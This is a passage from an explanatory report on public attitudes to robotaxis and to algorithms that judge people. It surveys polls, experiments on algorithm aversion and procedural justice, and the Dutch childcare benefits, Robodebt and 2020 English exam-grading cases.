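| Expect a negative effect on the job market | 43% | 43% |
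| Say driverless taxis are available locally | 12% | 19% |

Allowing for sampling error, enthusiasm probably rose by between 2 and 12 points after September. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but one poll showing an increase after two showing little change is weak evidence of a trend.

The share of Americans who think a driverless car is currently safer than one driven by an average person has not changed. Most Americans evidently either haven't heard about Waymo's good record on injuries or aren't convinced by it. However, YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and for most companies other than Waymo, the answer that best fits the evidence is "not sure", which 15% chose.

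The regional results don't support the idea that enthusiasm rose because people saw the cars on their own streets. If that were the cause, the increase should be largest where robotaxis are most common. Enthusiasm rose from 30% to 39% in the West, where Waymo has its oldest services, but it also rose from 21% to 33% in the Midwest, which had almost no robotaxi service. It hardly changed in the Northeast. The comparison is rough because each of these regions had only about 200 to 280 respondents. National news coverage or a general change in attitudes to artificial intelligence could also explain the increase.

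Los Angeles is a useful place to study the effects of exposure because Waymo already carries paying riders there. University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year, while 28% had used an ordinary one such as Uber or Lyft. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest share for any form of transport in the survey. Waymo serves only part of the county, so many of these residents may rarely see one of its cars. The researchers also could not tell whether people distrusted the cars themselves or the way other drivers would react to them.

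The same residents viewed driverless cars more favourably when asked about danger from other people. About 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. For a woman travelling alone at night, the absence of a driver may be the main attraction, even if she doubts how well the car drives.

Evidence from San Francisco is more encouraging for the companies. Support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from less than half in 2023 to about two thirds in 2025, according to polls for GrowSF, a local political group. Because these polls tracked one city while Waymo's service grew rapidly, they come closer to testing the effect of living with the cars than a single national survey does. But they cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of Cruise's departure, which removed the company with the worse reputation.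 They also predate the city's December 2025 power cut.

### Using a service without approving of it

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that the share of Americans who would consider using Waymo had grown, but Americans' overall impression of the company had declined.

Consideration can rise while impression falls because they measure different things. Consideration is the share of people who would think of using a brand. Impression is the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. For example, a robotaxi company might start with 10% of people liking it, 5% disliking it and the rest having no view. If expanding to new cities creates both supporters and opponents, so that 15% like it and 15% dislike it, the company has more potential customers but its impression score falls from 5 to 0.

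Some individuals are also willing to ride in driverless cars without supporting the service, like the nurse who takes a robotaxi home and signs petitions against it. In the May 2026 poll, 36% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car or said they would want to, but only 31% supported allowing driverless taxis where they live. At least 5% of respondents therefore had ridden or would want to, but did not support allowing the taxis.

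People mostly cite convenience as their reason for choosing a driverless taxi. Asked about its advantages over a taxi with a driver, 45% of the American respondents picked not having to tip, 40% picked availability at all hours, and 34% picked not having to talk to anyone. Only 17% picked fewer accidents. People who choose a driverless taxi for convenience have not necessarily formed a view about whether the cars should be on the road.

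British polls suggest that use would depend heavily on the terms. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85% preferred a taxi with a human driver to a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. But a company that doesn't have to pay drivers may be able to charge less. Opinium found that 28% would be likely to use a driverless vehicle to get to a medical appointment, and the same share to get to the airport. The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey of 1,000 adults.

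If robotaxis were full of passengers, that would show only that enough people think the ride is worth the price, and those people could be a small part of the population. In Los Angeles County, the 5% who had used the service would be several hundred thousand people.

### Differences between places

Britons are unusually hostile to driverless cars. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 of them whether Britain should allow fully driverless cars on its roads, and 62% said no while 20% said yes. In the same poll, 68% said they would be unwilling to ride in one, most of them very unwilling. In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Singapore and the United States (AutoSpies, *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World*, 2026). Singapore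 stood out, with 43% positive about the technology.

An older poll by the law firm Kennedys, reported in *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*, shows the same pattern, with support at 28% in Britain, 45% in Singapore and 63% in China.

YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most people in the city were uncomfortable with the cars, but also that Londoners tended to believe they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Someone who holds both views may only want the companies to wait, which is a weaker objection than wanting the cars banned for good. The November figures cannot show how years of exposure would affect these attitudes, because London's robotaxis had only recently received their licences, in August 2026.

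*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using surveys of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be in a driverless car on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 57% chose a number from 0 to 3, which the researchers counted as uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, while Americans were less comfortable than average. The United States had more robotaxis than any other country surveyed (China was not included), so having the cars does not by itself make a nation comfortable with them. However, the surveys ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and the American one took place in 2024, when few cities had a robotaxi service.

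Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses from artificial intelligence. The rest is variation among people in the same country. In the United States in May 2026, 47% of adults under 30 were enthusiastic about driverless cars, compared with 16% of those aged 65 or over. Enthusiasm was also higher in households with incomes above $100,000 (44%) than in those below $50,000 (26%). Democrats and Republicans were only four points apart.

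### Does bad driving make people want machines?

People who see dangerous driving every day might welcome a machine that does not speed or get distracted by a phone. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, tested this with a Pew survey of 5,410 Americans from August 2024. Respondents said how serious a problem each of six hazards was where they lived, including speeding, aggressive driving and phone use, and whether artificial intelligence would be better or worse than a person at driving someone from one place to another.

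Among people with similar attitudes to artificial intelligence in general, those who saw more serious problems with local driving rated the machine slightly higher, by 0.037 points on a four-point scale for each step in concern. But people who were more concerned also tended to be less favourable towards artificial intelligence, which lowered their rating by 0.025 points per step. The net effect was 0.012 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

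Rafe and Das measured how serious people thought the problems were, not whether they were getting worse, although the paper's title refers to deterioration. Their results give companies little reason to hope that frustration with human drivers will win support for robotaxis. General attitudes to artificial intelligence mattered about nine times as much as the direct effect of local driving. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, by Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), used the same survey and found that people's ratings of machines against human drivers followed their trust in artificial intelligence rather than their worry about it. This fits the role of trust in Liu's experiments.

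### Jobs and inequality

In the American polls, expectations about road safety improved between September 2025 and May 2026, but the share who expected driverless cars to harm the job market stayed at 43%. In May, 59% of respondents named job losses for drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses more than anything else about the cars.

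UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes urban planning researcher Behram Wali's analysis of survey answers from 4,631 Americans. About 85% expected ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. More than 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, while about 6% thought they would narrow it. The university published the results in 2026, but Pew had collected the answers in November 2021, before most Americans had a chance to see a robotaxi.

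Wali argues that fear of job losses and inequality makes people less willing to use driverless cars, and that companies and governments cannot overcome this fear by making people more familiar with the technology. He recommends retraining for drivers and a stronger social safety net. His own results complicate the claim about willingness, because people with more education and higher incomes were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Lower-income and rural respondents were less willing to ride and also worried about the economic effects. Expecting job losses may be a stronger reason to oppose a robotaxi service than to avoid riding in its cars, as it was for the unions and council members who tried to keep robotaxis out of their cities.

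The worry about jobs is also better founded than the worry about crashes. Waymo's cars probably do not injure more people than human drivers do, and better information could change the minds of people who think they do. But robotaxis are meant to replace paid drivers, and it is unclear how many will lose work and what will happen to them.

### How lifts lost their operators

Lifts once had drivers too, called operators, who worked the controls, opened the doors and stopped the lift level with the floor. Push-button lifts that needed no operator existed by about 1900, but the American historian Lee Gray told the broadcaster NPR in 2015 that early passengers would step into one, see nobody at the controls and walk straight out. Large buildings mostly kept their operators for another half century.

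In September 1945, around 15,000 lift operators, doormen and other building workers went on strike in New York, and office workers could not reach their desks. The strike gave owners a strong reason to want lifts that ran without staff. In 1950 the manufacturer Otis installed a fully automatic system in an office tower in Dallas, and others soon followed. The industry reassured passengers with advertisements, recorded voices, emergency telephones and a prominent stop button. The operators were right to fear for their jobs. The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census that had disappeared mainly because of automation.

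The history of automatic lifts gives limited support to the idea that people accept a machine once they have lived with it. Most passengers and building owners remained unconvinced for 50 years after the technology became available, and labour costs and a strike did much to change that. Owners made the decision, so when one replaced the operator with buttons, a typist on the twentieth floor had to use the lift or climb the stairs. At first she probably tolerated the automatic lift more than she accepted it, although people who grew up with such lifts hardly think about them.

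Lifts also had advantages that robotaxis lack. A lift moves along a fixed shaft, behind doors that keep other people out, so it has few situations to deal with and endangers hardly anyone except its passengers. Engineers could write down its rules and inspectors could check them, which is much harder with a machine-learning system. An uneasy passenger could press the stop button, and a stopped lift was usually an inconvenience. Other people on the street have no stop button for a robotaxi, and one that stops may block an ambulance.

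Driverless trains have many of the same advantages as lifts. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Underground service, especially with staff on board, but most were uncomfortable with self-driving cars. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers in a cab since 1987, with a staff member on each train. The poll cannot show whether Londoners are comfortable because of this experience or because a train stays on its track.

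## Do people accept algorithms that judge them?

An algorithm may judge a parent who claims childcare money or a person who applies for a job. Research on how people react to such judgements began with the puzzle of why many professionals kept relying on their own judgement when statistical formulas were more accurate. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with formulas, on questions such as who would break parole, and found that the formulas did better. A later review of 136 studies found that algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average.

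Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs at least as well. In their experiments, an "algorithm" can be anything from a machine-learning system to a simple average.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used test scores, essay quality and similar information to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model also predicted the students' ranks.

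One group of participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own next 10 predictions or on the model's, at a dollar for each prediction within 5 points of the true result.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model outperform the human, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Participants were about as confident in themselves whether or not they had seen their own larger errors.

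The admissions model was not very good. Its predictions were off by 22 points on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and guessing 50 for every student would have been off by about 25. It was therefore reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the model, but not to choose their own predictions over it, which cost them about 40 cents on average. The model's poor accuracy does not explain the whole effect. When 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a model made about half as much error as they did, but seeing its results still made people less willing to use it.

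*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2016 follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. That remedy suits a caseworker who uses a fraud model but doesn't help the parent being scored, who cannot adjust the score.

### Preferring the algorithm's estimate

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then estimated again, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, reads advice of 170 and changes the answer to 160 has moved 50% of the way.

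Logg and colleagues gave participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When 202 participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates 45% of the way towards the advice if they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they were told it came from people. The gap was similar for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts (37% and 21%) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected participants to prefer human advice.

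People preferred algorithmic advice but did not fully defer to it. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, which made it much more reliable than any single guess, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards the algorithm's. Seventy professionals in American national security were even less willing to adjust, giving little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

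### Moral decisions

The results looked very different when lives or liberty were at stake. In the nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Canadians whether it was appropriate for a person or a computer to make such decisions. Each participant usually read about only one of the two. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

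| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| The same surgery, successful | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist (good and bad outcomes combined) | 3.5 | 1.9 |

A good outcome raised the ratings but did not remove the gap between human and machine. In the drone study, that gap was more than twice as large as the difference in ratings between a strike that killed the terrorist and one that killed four children.

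Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they believe a machine cannot fully think or feel. Participants in the parole study rated the computer's capacity for feelings at 1.2 out of 5, and such ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap. But a direct test gave this idea little support. When the researchers gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with somewhat more feeling but did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker.

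### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict between the first two sets of experiments comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm fail. Logg's participants had not. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results mostly preferred it too, or were about evenly split. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any past results, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's estimate. Only 66% chose it over their own, so some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is confidence in oneself.

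Logg measured whether people believed an algorithm's estimate (theoretical authority), whereas Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should make the decision (practical authority). Someone can think that a program estimates the risk of surgery well and still want a doctor to decide. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a choice, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone.

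The human alternatives also differed in expertise. Logg's participants compared the algorithm with anonymous members of the public, who had no special knowledge of songs or airports. Bigman and Gray's compared it with a doctor, a colonel, or a parole committee of legal and mental health experts.

Better performance can overcome the objection, but perhaps only if people can see the comparison. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. That share was 72% when the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. Other participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated either the doctor or the computer alone. Their ratings of either one were not clearly different when its success rate was 95% instead of 75%. A benefits office that advertises a 95% accurate fraud model may therefore persuade few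 people unless it also says how often its caseworkers are right.

### Procedural justice

In nearly all of these experiments, participants used an algorithm or watched others use one. People being judged by an algorithm have different concerns. In the 1970s, the researchers John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of settling legal disputes and found that people thought a procedure fairer if it let them present their own case, even when they lost. The psychologist Tom Tyler later found that people in Chicago judged the police and courts by the result, but also by whether officials had listened to them, applied the rules consistently and treated them with respect. Researchers call the fairness of a process procedural justice.

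A fair procedure can make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them, but it does not always outweigh the result. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin cite research on American courts showing that people who disagreed with a ruling tended to see the court as less legitimate.

A fraud model is consistent because it gives identical claims the same score, while two caseworkers might disagree. However, it gives claimants little voice in the decision. A parent may have moved house and changed working hours in the same month because of a divorce, but the form has no box for that, so the explanation cannot affect the score. David Newman and colleagues (2020) found that people considered algorithmic hiring decisions less fair because they thought an algorithm reduced a person to numbers and left out context.

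Letting people comment on a decision can make them think the procedure fairer, even when their comments cannot change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could comment only after the target was set thought the procedure fairer than those who could not comment at all, though less fair than those who could comment beforehand. A benefits office could therefore make its fraud model seem more legitimate by adding a complaints form that nobody reads, without giving claimants any real way to contest the model's results.

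### Winning, losing and the right to appeal

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a study of companies' decisions, shows the effect of the outcome most clearly. The researchers ran nine surveys, each with about 400 to 500 people in the United States. Participants read up to 30 short descriptions of decisions about hiring, insurance claims, online advertisements, music or videos, and rated each decision's legitimacy from −100 to 100. The details in the descriptions varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

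| What participants read about the algorithm's decision | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 33 | −4 |
| The person can appeal to a review board | 36 | 18 |
| The decision was partly based on race | −34 | −44 |
| Partly based on race, with an appeal | −25 | −33 |

The right to appeal barely changed ratings of good outcomes but raised ratings of bad ones by 22 points, which halved the gap between them. Nobody in the descriptions had appealed, so the possibility of appealing was enough to raise the ratings. The right to appeal did not make decisions based on race acceptable, and people rejected those decisions even when the person affected had benefited.

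Two other safeguards, an outside audit and an impact assessment, had small or negative effects compared with only telling people that a computer had made the decision. Companies and legislators often favour such measures because they are easier to provide than an appeal, but an audit of the whole system gives a rejected applicant no way to change the decision.

For hiring and insurance, a good outcome scored 23 and a bad one −3. The difference was larger for music and advertisements, perhaps because people expect a computer to get such easy things right. Getting a good outcome probably matters more in real life than it did in the study, since participants read about a stranger who was or was not hired at a grocery store.

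Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) told workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, about an algorithm for awarding a valuable qualification on the site. They then told each worker whether the algorithm had decided in their favour. Workers who got a favourable decision thought the algorithm was fairer than those who didn't. The decision affected workers' views more than being told that the algorithm was heavily biased against particular groups. A benefits office that surveyed only successful claimants would therefore overestimate how fair claimants as a whole think its model is.

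### Is the human alternative any better?

In Martin and Waldman's surveys, it made little difference whether a person or a computer decided. With the same mix of outcomes and reasons, human decisions averaged −17 and algorithmic ones −21. In a companion study of public authorities, Waldman and Martin asked 305 people about human decisions and 294 about algorithmic ones, on matters from repairing potholes to health benefits, policing and parole. The averages were again close, at about −9 for humans and −7 for algorithms.

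The gap in Bigman and Gray's parole study was much larger, probably in part because participants read that the human committee was a panel of experts and that the decision involved the prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony. Waldman and Martin told everyone that between 10% and 50% of the decisions were wrong, whoever had made them. People who learn that the parole board often makes mistakes have less reason to prefer it.

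Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating of human decisions by 15 points and that of algorithmic decisions by 11. This smaller penalty for algorithms seems to contradict Dietvorst, but his participants watched a model make particular mistakes and then had to bet on it, whereas these participants only read an error rate. Mistakes may damage an algorithm's reputation more when people see them one by one, as in news reports about individual victims.

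The stakes mattered too. Algorithmic decisions about potholes averaged 2, those about health benefits −11 and those about parole −13. Supervision made more difference than the type of decision:

| How the authority used the algorithm | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| A professional oversees it | 9 |
| The authority tells citizens about it | −4 |
| Neither | −26 |

Oversight helped most in parole and policing and hardly at all for potholes. In the company surveys, however, hiring an overseer did no better than telling people about the computer. This may be because only the government descriptions mentioned an error rate, which gave the overseer something to correct.

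Participants in other experiments also viewed decisions more favourably when a person was involved. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared four arrangements, from full human discretion to full automation, in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People thought the process fairest when a machine made predictions and humans stayed closely involved, and least fair when the machine decided alone. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis with 164 participants, found that Dutch citizens saw automated decisions as less legitimate when there was no human oversight or when the task was complex.

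None of these experiments measured how much participants trusted the officials who would otherwise decide. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) came closer with an experiment on traffic policing, in which Black Americans viewed automated enforcement more favourably when the police force lacked Black officers. For someone who expects a hostile official, replacing that official's discretion with a machine that treats everyone alike may be a benefit.

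### Larger and newer studies

People prefer algorithms for some tasks and humans for others, rather than disliking algorithms in general. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* They found that people preferred artificial intelligence when they thought it more capable than humans and did not think the task required attention to their individual circumstances. Otherwise, they preferred a human. People tended to favour machines for sorting large amounts of data or detecting fraud, and humans for therapy, medical diagnosis and job interviews.

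This account fits the older experiments well, since deciding on a prisoner's release seems to require personal attention and guessing a stranger's weight does not. It also fits the everyday behaviour that Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) describe, in which over a billion people use Google Maps while many prefer not to have an algorithm make medical decisions. But the preference for machines in fraud detection may depend on which side of the decision people imagine themselves on. A taxpayer can think of fraud detection as sorting data, while a parent whose payment has stopped wants somebody to look at their family's circumstances.

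*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications, describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, with more support for systems that help people than for those that replace human judgement or threaten rights. Nearly 60% of the publications relied on surveys and only 12% on survey experiments, so most of this evidence concerns what people say about artificial intelligence, often without having dealt with it.

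Most of the experiments also predate conversational chatbots, which may weaken the objection that a machine cannot listen or explain itself. Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, with advice from the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. Gray had also worked on the 2018 studies of moral decisions, and the results are compatible because advice leaves the decision with the person who asked for it. However, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that people trusted an artificial moral adviser less than a human one who gave the same advice.

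In the most informative recent test, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 people applying for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by a human, and they rated the interview about as highly.

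These applicants chose the machine for a task in which people usually say they prefer a human. Some may have wanted an interview right away, and others may have expected less prejudice or felt less nervous. Unlike a scoring model, the AI also let them speak for themselves. But it only asked the questions, and human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

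## What happened when governments let algorithms decide about citizens?

People who depend on a public authority can rarely choose between a machine and a person, as the job applicants in the Philippines could. Official inquiries, courts and audits have examined how governments used algorithms for childcare benefits in the Netherlands, benefit debts in Australia, exam grades in England and welfare applications in Amsterdam. The Dutch tax authority and the city of Amsterdam used machine learning, while the Australian and English authorities used formulas that people had written.

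### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Before parliament passed the law, the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a clause letting officials depart from the rules in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the cabinet effectively argued that the benefits office had to run like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

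In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake Dutch addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised a tougher line. The benefits office got €25 million for extra checks and had to earn the money back every year by cutting the number of benefits it awarded wrongly.

The office also started using a risk model that year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, examined it in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on past applications that had been found correct or incorrect. It scored each new application from 0 to 1, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Caseworkers checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had picked them. Meanwhile, the office could hold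 back the payment and ask for documents, as in the imaginary case of the parent and the fraud model.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found that the model used this indicator from March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, and the tax authority said it had been used since 2013. Not being a citizen raised an applicant's score, but not enough on its own to make it high. The data protection authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office had already removed the indicator, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

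Amnesty International called the model "a xenophobic algorithm based on racial profiling", as DutchNews (2021) reported. DutchNews later reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) that dual nationality counted as a risk factor. The regulator found that this model did not use dual nationality as a risk factor and treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch. But the office had unlawfully kept records of second nationalities, and had also used nationality in a discriminatory way when investigating organised fraud.

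A high score led to a delay and a check. Families were ruined mostly by what officials did when they found a mistake. If a parent had not paid the full personal contribution, or a signature was missing, the office reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. For example, a family that received €9,000 and paid €200 too little of its own share could owe the full €9,000, although it had already spent the money on childcare.

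Parents the office suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan based on their income. Reporting late that childcare had ended was a common reason for suspicion. These parents had to repay in 24 equal instalments, which would be €375 a month for this family, or risk losing their car or home. Poorer families generally faced the largest debts because they received larger allowances.

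The law did not require any of this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the office could reclaim less and should assess each case on its merits, and called the strict approach only "arguable". The office chose that approach, and the Council of State upheld it in court until October 2019.

The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents in a group were in the wrong. They had no figures to support the ratio, and innocent parents had almost no way to clear themselves.

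It is hard to say how many families the risk model harmed. One employee told the data protection authority that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, apparently each month. That would make about 3,100 applications in the 31 months for which the regulator could document the nationality indicator. The office also said that it checked nearly everything with a score above 0.8, which could mean more. But officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and were already reclaiming full sums before the model existed. The model discriminated in choosing whom to check, but it did not set the size of the debts. (The parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on politicians, officials and judges, but risk profiles were outside its remit.)

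Victims wrote to the responsible minister in December 2013. The National Ombudsman published a critical report about 232 families in August 2017, but the tax authority treated their case as isolated for almost two more years. The authority stopped reclaiming full sums only in late 2019, after the Council of State changed its position. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month after the parliamentary report, and his party won the election two months later. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

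### Robodebt and the invented debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had figures from employers covering longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the two. Its computers spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings reported for a fortnight, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and asked for evidence to the contrary. If none came, it demanded money back.

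In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She is unemployed for the other half, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full A$500 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
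| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

The computer would show a debt of 13 times A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Her reports and the tax record both total A$26,000 for the year, but averaging assigns half of those wages to months when she had no job.

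Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. Austaxpolicy points out that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year because it does not match the academic year. Peter Whiteford, an Australian social policy researcher, warned about the method in 2017. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

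The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The judge noted that many of them could hardly afford to pay and were badly placed to challenge a government department.

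Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. The scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it was operating lawfully. It stopped in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

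When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Later evidence made this look too generous. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*) and referred six people to the country's new anti-corruption body.

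The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared four of the six but found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials helping to prepare the 2015 cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, so the Ombudsman did not know the truth when carrying out the independent check that allowed Robodebt to resume. The commission did not refer either of the two for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial.

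### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, to arrange for students to get grades anyway, and to keep the national results close to those of earlier years. Ofqual consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses.

Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from best to worst. Ofqual expected the grades to be too generous, so for larger groups its formula used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It started with the grades that previous students at the same school had achieved in the subject, adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse than those students in earlier exams, and assigned them in order of rank.

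A hypothetical college has 20 students taking chemistry A-level, an exam that decides university places. In the past three years, nobody got the top grade and one student in 20 failed. If this year's students did about as well in earlier exams as those students had, nobody can get the top grade under the formula. The top-ranked student gets the next grade down, even if she is the best chemist the college has ever taught. The student ranked last fails, even if his teacher is sure he would have passed.

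The formula treated small groups differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next student's grade. For groups of about five or fewer, Ofqual used the teacher's grade, and for groups of up to about 15 it combined the teacher's grade with the statistical one. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students more often kept their teachers' generous grades. The share of top grades (A and A*) rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, but by only 2 points at state comprehensives.

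Students received their A-level results on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and some students lost university places the same day. Students could not appeal on the grounds that their teacher had proposed a higher grade. Protesters gathered outside the education ministry. On 17 August the government dropped the formula and let students have the teacher's grade if it was higher. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although it had held down the national average as ministers had asked.

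The teachers' grades were also inaccurate. They raised the share of top grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and universities had to find room for thousands of extra students. The formula's national results were probably closer to what exams would have produced. But students cared about their own grades, and the formula had no information about individual students beyond their place in a ranking.

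### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

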